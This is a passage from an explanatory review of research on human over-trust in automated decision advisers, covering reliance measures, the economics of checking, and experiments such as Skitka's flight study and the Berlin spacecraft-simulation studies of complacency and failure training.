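# Training and interface methods for reducing over-trust in automated decision advisers

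## What over-trust in an automated adviser is and how it is measured

An automated adviser is a system that alerts a person to something or recommends a decision, but leaves the decision to that person. For example, a spelling checker underlines a word and offers a replacement, which the writer can accept or ignore. Far more is at stake when the alerting system in an airliner's cockpit warns of an engine fire and the crew has to decide whether to shut the engine down. Researchers also call these systems "decision aids" or "decision support systems".

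Most advisers that people keep using are right most of the time, so users come to check them less and miss the cases in which they are wrong. "Over-trust" is a loose name for this problem, and researchers use more specific terms to measure it. An adviser's *reliability* is the share of cases in which it is right. *Over-reliance* means accepting its output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting its output when it is right. Users show *appropriate reliance* when they can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

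Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) explain in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that many advisers both raise alerts and recommend actions, and that each function has its own kind of error. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the adviser gave no alert, as when a writer types "form" for "from" and leaves it because the spell checker didn't underline it. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the writer accepts a replacement that changes the meaning of the sentence. Both may result from *complacency*, which is checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation bias* is the habit of using an adviser's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself. The errors of very reliable advisers are also harder to catch because they are rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the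 *low-prevalence effect*).

### The founding experiment

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without one. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events in total.

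Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended the response. It stayed silent on six events, and on six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka puts its reliability at 94% for alerts and 94% for instructions, or 88% over all the events. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Students could therefore respond correctly to every event by checking the instruments.

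Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%). One student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. These commission errors have no comparison figure because a person without an aid cannot follow its bad advice.

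The aid nevertheless did more good than harm. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who did not. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. Removing the aid would therefore have prevented the new errors but lowered the total score. The 3% figure also needs careful interpretation, because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it, and the unaided students got only 82% of the ordinary events right. The participants were also students working in a laboratory for course credit, with an aid that failed twelve times in about an hour.

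### Trust and reliance

The students with the aid underestimated its reliability. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. They still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions.

Results like this are why researchers separate trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, a belief that someone or something will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, so an experimenter can observe it directly. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice anyway because it still seems the best option. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence can also change how people use advice, and *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues,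 2025) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

Professionals show the same gap. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which pilots received a false engine-fire message. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, though the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

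People's stated reliance on an AI system partly predicts how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.425 between the two, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. This link is too weak for a questionnaire to replace a test of behaviour, so trainees who finish a course with more cautious opinions of their adviser may still miss its next error.

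Recording only people's decisions doesn't show whether someone who accepted a wrong diagnosis never looked at the evidence or looked and misread it. To measure complacency directly, Bahner and colleagues hid the instrument readings in a simulated spacecraft until a participant clicked on them. Verifying a diagnosis required certain readings, and the researchers calculated what share of these the participant had opened before acting on it. A score of zero meant no checking and one meant complete checking.

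### Four outcomes

In a choice between two options, the advice can be right or wrong and the user can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes. Schoeffer and colleagues call them correct adherence, wrong adherence, correct overriding and wrong overriding. Wrong adherence, which means accepting wrong advice, is over-reliance. Wrong overriding, which means rejecting right advice, is under-reliance.

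Take 100 cases in which the adviser is right 80 times. Some intervention, perhaps a warning or a new screen layout, changes how users respond:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right (80 cases) | Right decision: 76 before, 66 after | Wrong decision: 4 before, 14 after |
| Adviser wrong (20 cases) | Wrong decision: 14 before, 8 after | Right decision: 6 before, 12 after |

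Over-reliance falls from 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations (70%) to 8 (40%), but under-reliance rises from 4 of the 80 correct recommendations (5%) to 14 (17.5%). Users avoid six errors but make ten new ones, so correct decisions fall from 82 to 78. Reporting only over-reliance would make this result look like a success. The drop in over-reliance is larger in percentage points, despite involving fewer decisions, because only 20 recommendations are wrong.

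In Schoeffer and colleagues' algebra, final accuracy equals the adviser's accuracy, plus correct rejections, minus wrong rejections. Before the intervention, that is 80 + 6 − 4 = 82, so the users improved on the adviser. Afterwards, it is 80 + 12 − 14 = 78, so the adviser would have done better alone.

Whether such a trade is bad depends on the relative harm of the two kinds of error and on the adviser's reliability, neither of which the table shows. The six errors avoided outweigh the ten added if accepting wrong advice does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. If the adviser had been right in only 60 of the 100 cases, the same change in acceptance rates would have raised correct decisions from 69 to 73.5. The break-even point is a reliability of about 71%. Experiments that deliberately include many adviser errors will therefore tend to favour any method that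 makes users more sceptical, and those results may reverse with a more reliable adviser.

One might still read the example as a gain in judgement, since over-reliance fell by 30 percentage points while under-reliance rose by only 12.5. Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people separate a signal from noise, gives a way to check. Suppose that each recommendation appears more or less convincing to the user, who accepts it if it clears some threshold. Right recommendations appear more convincing on average than wrong ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is an index called d′:

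d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Before the intervention d′ is 1.645 − 0.524 = 1.12, and afterwards it is 0.935 + 0.253 = 1.19. If users had only raised their threshold until over-reliance fell to 40%, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, they would have accepted about 65 of the right answers. They accepted 66, so nearly all of the change comes from a stricter threshold.

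Researchers evaluating a countermeasure to over-trust therefore need to determine whether it helps users tell right advice from wrong or only makes them accept less advice overall. To do so, they need to know how often users accept wrong advice, how often users reject right advice, and how reliable the adviser is.

Total accuracy also doesn't show whether users can tell right advice from wrong. If the users in the example accepted everything after the intervention, correct decisions would rise from 78 to 80, but the users would catch no errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real case in which adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

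Under-reliance should be counted too. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 people doing a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, starts from the observation that users of such aids typically perform below the best possible level because they use them too little. *Algorithm aversion* means distrusting automated advice more than its record warrants, though some studies measure it simply as rejecting correct advice.

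### Why many studies ask for the user's own answer first

The four-outcome table does not show why a user accepted correct advice. The user may have weighed the advice or may already have had the same answer in mind. Schemmer and colleagues argue that an experimenter cannot tell these cases apart without a record of the user's own answer. They recommend a sequence from older research on human advisers, in which the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. They exclude cases where the first answer matches the advice, because those cases provide no evidence about reliance.

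Suppose the users in the example had answered alone first and got 75 of the 100 cases right. In 60 cases they and the adviser were both right, and in 5 both were wrong. That leaves 35 disagreements, with the adviser right in 20 and the user right in 15. If users keep their answer whenever the adviser agrees with them, the earlier totals turn into these:

| Among the 35 disagreements | Before | After |
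|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (of 20) | 16 (80%) | 6 (30%) |
| Kept own right answer (of 15) | 6 (40%) | 12 (80%) |
| Followed the adviser (of 35) | 25 (71%) | 9 (26%) |

The first row is *relative AI reliance* (RAIR), and the second is *relative self-reliance* (RSR). In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) give formulas for all three rows and call the third the switch fraction. In these invented figures, the intervention clearly makes users rely less on the advice, whether it is right or wrong. Before the intervention, they followed 80% of the right advice that they disagreed with and 60% of the wrong advice, a gap of 20 points. Afterwards they follow 30% and 20%, which halves the gap, and mostly keep their initial answers.

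Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with an AI adviser do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they accept the AI's advice too rarely. Yet the same experimenters find that most of the lost performance comes from accepting wrong advice, so they diagnose over-reliance. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that the user follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information.

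Applied to the example, the method works like this. Assume that the ideal decision-maker could settle every disagreement correctly. That would give 95 right decisions, and it would mean following the adviser in 20 of the 35 disagreements. The users followed it in 25. Anyone who follows it 25 times must go wrong at least five times, so the best possible score at that rate is 90. The users scored 82. Five decisions were lost by following too often, which is *reliance loss*, and eight by following in the wrong cases, which is *discrimination loss*. After the intervention the users follow only nine times. The best possible score at that rate is 84 and they get 78, so reliance loss has grown to eleven decisions and discrimination loss has shrunk to six. (Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining human and AI could add, here 95 − 80 = 15.)

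The drop in discrimination loss from eight to six is not evidence of better judgement, because a user who follows almost no advice has few chances to follow wrong advice. A user who rejected all advice would have a discrimination loss of zero. Separating the two losses is still useful because they call for different remedies. Guo and colleagues suggest that telling users how accurate the AI is may correct a mistaken belief about it, whereas users who fail to use the information in each case may need better incentives, better displays, or *cognitive forcing*, an interface step that makes users think before they can accept advice. They reanalysed three well-known experiments and found sources of loss in each that the original interpretation had missed.

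Recording a first answer has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the advice arrives, and that people may anchor on their first guess once they have given it. Asking for that guess is also a form of cognitive forcing, so a study that does it in every condition may well find less over-reliance than the same adviser would produce in ordinary use, where people see the recommendation from the start.

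### One word, several measures

Researchers have not settled on any of these measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched two databases for experiments on AI-advised decisions from 2018 onward. Of the 729 results, they kept the 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten measured whether users ended up following correct or incorrect advice. Another ten examined cases where the advice differed from the user's recorded first answer. The remaining two measured how far the AI dominated the decision, for better or worse.

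Researchers use the term "over-reliance" inconsistently. When a user starts out wrong, sees correct advice and switches to it, most researchers would call that appropriate reliance, but the dominance approach calls it "beneficial over-reliance". Definitions also differ in how they calculate the rate of over-reliance. In the example, users accepted 14 of 20 wrong recommendations before the intervention, which is a rate of 70% if every acceptance of wrong advice counts. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which the user began with the right answer and gave it up for wrong advice. This happened in nine of 15 possible cases, or 60%. An appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis divides the same nine cases by all 35 disagreements, which gives 26%. A reader who compares percentages across studies without checking the denominators could think these three figures describe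 different groups of users.

The studies also differ in which measures they report. Of the 22 studies in the review, 16 report accuracy, the most common measure, and 13 report over-reliance. Only eight report under-reliance by that name. Ten report RAIR, which partly overlaps with it, but four of the studies that report over-reliance report neither. For those four, a reader cannot tell from the reliance measures alone whether users got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice or just accepted less of it. Twenty studies recorded the user's own answer before showing the advice, in at least some of their experiments, so researchers know more about that arrangement than about showing the advice together with the task, as many working systems do.

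The participants are a larger problem for applying the results at work. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online for small payments, and only two used people with knowledge of the domain or of AI. The tasks included identifying birds, solving mazes and judging hotel reviews. Seven studies used a simulated AI. About half of the studies list their participants or tasks as a limitation, and Raees and Papangelis add that most measured isolated interactions rather than how reliance developed over time. The typical participant had no long history with the adviser and little to lose by being wrong, unlike a pilot or radiologist, who may work with the same adviser for years and answer for the outcome.

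## Why a usually correct adviser leads people to stop checking

When an adviser is usually right, someone who checks its advice for months will find nothing wrong most of the time. For example, a clerk might use an adviser that reads invoices and recommends whether to pay them. At first she compares every recommendation with the purchase order. The two nearly always agree, so most of her checks take a few minutes and change nothing. She starts to check only the invoices that look odd, and later only the large ones. The adviser makes mistakes as often as before, but she finds fewer of them because she checks less often. Her opinion of it improves, which gives her even less reason to check.

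Suppose the adviser is wrong on 5 invoices in 100 and a check catches four errors in five. If a clerk checks every invoice, she finds four errors per hundred, and the adviser looks 96% reliable. If she checks a random half, she finds two, and it looks 98% reliable. If she checks one in ten, she finds one error in every 250 invoices processed, and it looks 99.6% reliable. Its true reliability is 95% throughout, but it seems to improve because she counts unchecked invoices as correct. If she divided the errors she found by the number of invoices she checked, she would get an error rate of 4% every time. The apparent improvement can lead her to check even less, as long as the errors she misses stay hidden. A supplier whose invoice she wrongly refused will phone to complain, but one who received a double payment may not.

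Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe this process as one of two feedback loops. Good advice raises trust, trust reduces checking, and if nothing bad follows, the saved effort reinforces the habit of not checking. In the other loop, a failure lowers trust and users check more again. They expected a single failure to have much more effect than a single success. But a failure has this effect only if users notice it, and those who have stopped checking are the least likely to notice.

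### What a check is worth

Checking less can be the right thing to do. Let r be the adviser's reliability, d the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from an uncaught error and c the cost of a check. Checking pays when

(1 − r) · d · L > c

The left side is the chance that the advice is wrong, times the chance that the check reveals the error, times the loss that catching it prevents.

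Suppose an uncaught error costs the clerk's firm $500, and a check takes $4 of her time and catches 80% of errors. If the adviser is 90% reliable, a check saves $40 on average, ten times its cost. At 99% reliability it saves $4 and breaks even. At 99.9% it saves 40 cents, so checking every invoice would waste money. But if an error would cost $50,000, checking that same 99.9% reliable adviser saves $40 on average. A clerk who ends up checking only large invoices is therefore roughly following the rule that a check should save more than it costs.

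Someone who checks advice will sometimes reject it when it is correct, and the formula leaves out the harm this does. If the clerk refuses 2% of the sound invoices she checks, and each refusal costs $200, the break-even reliability falls from 99% to about 98%.

Each check takes minutes of the clerk's time at the end of a long day, while the firm bears the loss from an error, so a check can be worth making for the firm but not for her. The value of d also depends on how carefully she checks. If she only glances at the purchase order and catches one error in five, a check of the 99% adviser saves $1 on average. Unless the glance takes less than $1 worth of her time, she is right that her checks are a waste of time, even where careful ones would be worthwhile.

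### What a clean record shows

Users rarely know r and have to infer it from experience. Suppose someone has verified 100 recommendations and found no errors. An adviser with a 3% error rate would produce 100 correct recommendations in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so this record rules out only error rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level.

That isn't enough for the clerk, because at an error rate of 3%, each check would be worth $12, three times its cost. She would need about 300 error-free cases to rule out error rates above 1%, her break-even point. These figures also assume that checks catch every error. Hers miss a fifth, so 100 clean checks rule out only error rates above about 3.7%. She learns nothing about the error rate from invoices she accepts unchecked, so if she checks one in ten, she has to process thousands before she knows whether her policy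 is a good one.

### Fewer errors and worse checking

An adviser that is 90% reliable makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases. If its users catch 70% of them, 300 get through. An adviser that is 99% reliable makes 100 errors in the same number of cases. If its users have grown lax and catch only 20%, 80 get through. Even if they stopped checking altogether, only 100 would get through, which is still fewer than 300. So when an experiment finds that people catch a smaller share of a better adviser's errors, it does not follow that they are worse off with that adviser.

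The 99% adviser does more harm overall if its uncaught errors are, on average, more than 3.75 times as harmful as the 90% adviser's (300 ÷ 80). This could happen if its developers have eliminated routine mistakes but left errors in unusual cases, where a wrong decision does serious harm. Its reliability can also change. If a faulty update lowers its accuracy to 90% and its users still catch only 20% of errors, they will miss 800 in the next 10,000 cases. People who had always worked with a 90% adviser would have missed 300.

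The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a broader version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial process control. Designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that it does. Bainbridge doubted that anyone could do this well. Research on vigilance had found that even motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators who seldom do the job by hand also lose the skills they need when the machine fails. And if a computer weighs more factors than a person can consider in the time available, the operator can judge only whether its decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most investment in operator training.

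### Steady reliability and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this idea experimentally in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. In a simplified flight simulation, twenty-four people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to deal with any fault the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant at either 87.5% or 56.25% for some participants, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others.

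After about 20 minutes, participants caught roughly a third of failures when the system's reliability was constant, against about four fifths when it varied. The system failed about equally often in both conditions over the whole session, so the number of failures cannot explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that people settle into checking rarely when a system behaves predictably, while changes in its behaviour keep prompting them to check more. The system in this experiment corrected faults itself instead of recommending a response, so the result is more relevant to omission errors than to accepting bad recommendations.

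In the driving-simulator study *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a more reliable automated driving system increased people's trust and reduced their awareness of what was happening on the road.

### How the habit develops over time

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested the two feedback loops in Bahner and colleagues' simulated spacecraft, with its hidden instrument readings. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) fully describes the experiment, which the 2010 paper reported more briefly. Eighty-eight engineering students learned to diagnose faults by hand, then received an adviser that named each fault and carried out the repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. The experimenters told the students that the adviser was highly reliable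 but not perfect, and that they should verify every diagnosis.

The session ended with a wrong diagnosis. By then, half of the students had seen the adviser get 5 faults right in a row, and the other half had seen it get 20 right. In each half, one group of 22 had also seen it fail on the first fault.

Trust changed much as the researchers expected. Among students who had seen no failure, trust rose over the first 15 correct diagnoses, then dropped sharply when the adviser got one wrong. Students who had seen an early failure needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their original trust.

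Students' checking did not track their trust. Over the long session, students who had seen no failure opened 92.0% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and this share did not fall measurably as the correct diagnoses accumulated. Errors did not increase either. Of the students without an early failure, 6 of 22 (27%) followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 (14%) after 20. The groups are small, and a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 37 percentage points to a rise of 10, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase. Two hours is also very short for a habit that may take months or years to form at work, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge.

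The early failure had a clearer effect. In the long session, students who saw it opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and kept doing so even as their trust recovered. Across both session lengths, 2 of the 44 students who saw an early failure (5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who did not (20%). These results are the main reason to think that practice with failures might work as training.

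The experiment supports the corrective loop better than the loop towards complacency. The students had learned the task thoroughly, had just heard a warning, and could verify most diagnoses with a few clicks, all of which would keep them checking. An earlier experiment by the same group, with 56 students, did find some decline in checking over two hours with an adviser. Students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened about 93.5% of the essential ones, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than giving up on checking.

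### Looking without seeing

Some students accepted a wrong diagnosis even after opening the readings that contradicted it. In the 56-student experiment, 42 had an adviser and 14 worked without one. After 18 correct diagnoses, the adviser gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) accepted it. Thirteen of the 14 students without an adviser diagnosed the same fault correctly. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Even if all 24 students who caught the error had opened those readings too, a complete set led to a correct decision at most 24 times in 35 (69%). This rate is d in the cost rule, and it is well below 100% even for trained people with unambiguous evidence.

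As in Skitka's flight experiment, the adviser still helped overall. Students with an adviser correctly diagnosed nearly all of the 18 ordinary faults, compared with about 91% for students working alone. Including the fault where the adviser failed, students with an adviser got about 18.6 of 19 right, compared with about 17.3 for those working alone.

Manzey and colleagues found that students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it had not. This can't show that haste caused the misses, because anyone who spots a contradiction will stop to look at it. In the 88-student experiment, they therefore paused the simulation just after the final decision and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not report the contents correctly.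 Three recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the adviser's diagnosis, though the actual flow had been much lower. Only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had comparable trouble.

The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and compare it to cases where people fail to notice something right in front of them. Questioning students afterwards can't fully establish whether they never registered a reading or misremembered it to fit the diagnosis. Either way, software that records which screens a user has opened will count some of these students as careful checkers.

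### How much of the job the adviser does

An adviser may only raise an alarm, or it may also name the problem, recommend a response and carry it out if the user agrees. Researchers call how much it does the *degree of automation*. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined 18 experiments on the subject. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed and were less aware of the situation. These problems worsened most at the step from systems that help people interpret information to systems that help them choose an action. Many advisers are at that boundary, and a designer can often choose which side they fall on.

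The 56-student experiment compared three such designs and found only part of this pattern. One adviser gave a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and a third also carried them out after confirmation. The wrong diagnosis misled 43%, 50% and 36% of the students, with no significant difference, though groups of 14 were too small to detect a moderate one. Students using the third design did accept diagnoses faster, taking 20.9 seconds on average to identify a fault, compared with over 28 seconds in the other two groups, although all three received identical diagnoses. For the most complex faults, where verification meant trying control actions and watching the effect, students using the third design often skipped that step.

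The experiment also gave weak evidence for Bainbridge's point about skill. When the adviser was withdrawn, students who had made repairs themselves kept oxygen levels in range better than at the start, while those whose adviser had made the repairs did slightly worse. No group became worse at diagnosis. Two hours with an adviser is a weak test of skill loss, but the result suggests that people get out of practice mainly at the parts of the job they no longer do.

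### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even a user who still checks every recommendation is subject to the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* by having participants look for target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people give up each search sooner after a long run of images without a target.

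Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed a different explanation. People may see many of the rare targets but be so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it before they can stop themselves. They asked 20 young adults to find tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and let half of the participants correct their previous answer with a key press.

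| Images containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction | Tools missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Participants who could correct themselves fixed most of their misses of rare targets. The others slowed down by an average of 161 milliseconds after missing one, though nobody had told them they had, which also suggests that they noticed some of their misses. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence doesn't affect errors when people can correct them.

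This conclusion is too strong for a study with ten people per group. Misses in the correction group still rose from 4% to 10%, and a larger sample might have confirmed the increase. *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) later found that the effect persisted in a harder search of simulated baggage images, even when people could correct themselves. Letting people undo their last answer therefore helps them fix motor slips, but not targets they failed to see. Pace probably matters as well. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took under three seconds per image, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and a large radiology study found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

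Someone checking an adviser is looking for its errors, which make up 10% of cases when the adviser is 90% reliable and 1% when it is 99% reliable. If the search results carried over directly, this increase in reliability would lower the share of errors caught from roughly 80% to 70%. In the earlier example, the share fell from 70% to 20%. Rarity alone would not produce so large a drop, so most of it would have to come from people checking cursorily or not at all.

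### How users estimate reliability

People often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, unlike the clerk, who stops checking because she comes to overestimate the adviser. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites several findings of this underestimation, which may be because users expect perfection and give each error too much weight. Skitka's students also underestimated their aid's reliability, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

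Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how an AI tool's errors affect what people will pay to use it. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the success rates participants had just seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average. Between one failure and five, bids therefore fell by 6 cents while the expected value fell by 20, and bids were furthest below that value when the tool had failed only once. Participants may have bid too little partly because they disliked risk or doubted they could write a good prompt, since they had to write their own. Whether the tool had failed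 on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

Noticing a change in reliability is a separate skill. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed data from 60 people who inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an adviser. The adviser was 75% or 90% reliable at first, and its reliability then either stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants verified each output and pressed a button if they thought the adviser had become worse. After 100 cases, a participant had an even chance of reporting a drop of 4.6 points if the adviser began at 90%, but a drop of only 2.5 points was enough if it began at 75%.

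The fitted curves suggest that a good record mainly makes people slower to report a decline, rather than unable to see it. When accuracy had not dropped, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a drop with the 75% accurate adviser and a 9% chance with the 90% accurate one. When accuracy fell by 10 points, the chances were 91% and 94%. People using the better adviser distinguished real declines from false ones more accurately, partly because five extra errors are easier to notice when the usual number is 10 than when it is 25, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a decline. These participants were checking every case and watching for a decline, as instructed. Users who check one case in ten would need far longer to notice the same drop.

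If users don't overestimate the adviser, growing trust cannot fully explain why they check less. They may develop the habit without any particular belief about the adviser's reliability. Checking takes effort every time and seldom brings a visible reward, which is enough to make people do it less.

### Bias or a sensible use of attention

In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. Because nobody can watch everything at once, even an ideal monitor, who checked each source of information as often as its failure rate and importance warrant, would sometimes miss a failure while looking elsewhere. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out the best rate of checking and show that people check less often than that. The 1993 experiment counted missed failures without setting such a standard, so its participants may have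 checked the gauges about as often as they should have.

The Berlin group's measure of checking is a clear improvement, but it assumes that people should fully verify every diagnosis. Full checking is right only if its expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes, and the Berlin group did not assign a value to either. A student who opens 92% of the necessary readings may be slightly complacent or may be saving effort reasonably.

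Opening every reading without taking any of them in is harder to justify as a way to save effort, because students do part of the work of checking and get almost no benefit. But they had been told to verify each diagnosis, and clicking through the readings may have been the easiest way to comply.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because both involve attention moving away from the raw evidence. How far it moves depends on the person, the situation and the automated system, and a period without bad consequences encourages a further shift. They report that both problems affect experts as well as novices. Their account explains how people come to miss errors, and it is compatible with Moray and Inagaki's objection, since attention can move for good reasons or bad ones. Judging whether a particular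 shift was a mistake still requires weighing the effort of checking against the harm from missed errors.

Parasuraman and Manzey also hold that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. Their main evidence is a second experiment from 1993, in which 16 people who only had to monitor the gauges caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability was constant. But people miss rare targets even when searching is their only task, and they accept wrong advice in experiments where all they have to do is identify a bird.

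These findings may differ because the checks took different amounts of effort. Glancing at a gauge takes almost no effort unless a person is busy with something else, so a second task makes a large difference. Testing a diagnosis against the evidence takes a lot of effort even for someone with no other duties. In the 56-student experiment, students carried out 97.6% of the necessary checks when verifying a diagnosis took two readings and 91.1% when it also took control actions, although their other tasks were the same in both cases. If effort is the explanation, a competing task and a laborious check would both raise c in the cost rule.

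## Training people by letting the adviser fail

Seeing an adviser fail makes people check it more carefully, but a reliable adviser may go months without failing, and its users may then miss the failure. Trainers can instead have trainees practise with an adviser set to make mistakes, then tell them which ones they caught. For example, an invoice clerk might review ten recommendations on her first morning, two of them wrong, and learn at lunch whether she had approved either. Without this feedback the exercise could backfire, because each error she approved would look to her like another correct recommendation.

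Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the main experiments on this method.

### The spacecraft task

The group used AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a spacecraft cabin. Its five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure. They run on their own until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. The operator then has to find the cause, order the right repair from a menu, and control the faulty subsystem by hand for the minute the repair takes. Meanwhile, the operator has to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears.

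In the version Bahner and colleagues describe, an adviser called AFIRA raises an alarm when it detects a fault, names the cause and lists steps that the operator then carries out. AFIRA can fail by raising no alarm during a fault or by naming the wrong cause. Operators can discover either failure by checking the tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which appears for ten seconds when clicked.

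The two failures require different kinds of checking. Operators can notice a fault the adviser has missed only if they keep looking at readings while everything seems fine. They have to compare a wrong diagnosis with the relevant readings to reject it, but they do this after an alarm has got their attention.

### Practice with wrong diagnoses

The group first presented results on failure training at a conference in 2006 and published a journal report of an experiment with 24 participants in 2008. Some trainees saw the adviser give wrong diagnoses while they were learning to use it, whereas a control group was only told that it might fail. In the test that followed, those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the adviser's diagnoses more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that the training reduced complacency but might not remove it.

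The training's effect on commission errors is less clear. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of the participants in the 2008 report, or 5 of 24, followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. Five errors are hardly enough to show whether the training helped. If the two groups had 12 people each, chance alone would split the errors four to one or more unevenly about a third of the time.

The training made people check more, and the people who followed the wrong diagnosis were generally those who checked less. So the training probably prevents some errors, but people who check less may also differ in other ways, such as how well they understand the system.

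Surprisingly, the 2006 results also showed that trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses did not check the readings any more often while the adviser was silent. They had become more careful about its diagnoses but still relied on it to raise the alarm. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so they designed a second experiment to test the idea from the other direction.

### Practice with missed faults

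Twenty-four engineering students took part in this experiment, which Bahner and colleagues published in 2008. Each attended two four-hour sessions on different days. The researchers later excluded one student who had not followed the procedure. The students first learned to find and manage faults by hand. In the second session they practised with the adviser for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The experimenters warned all the students that the adviser could fail and that they should cross-check it.

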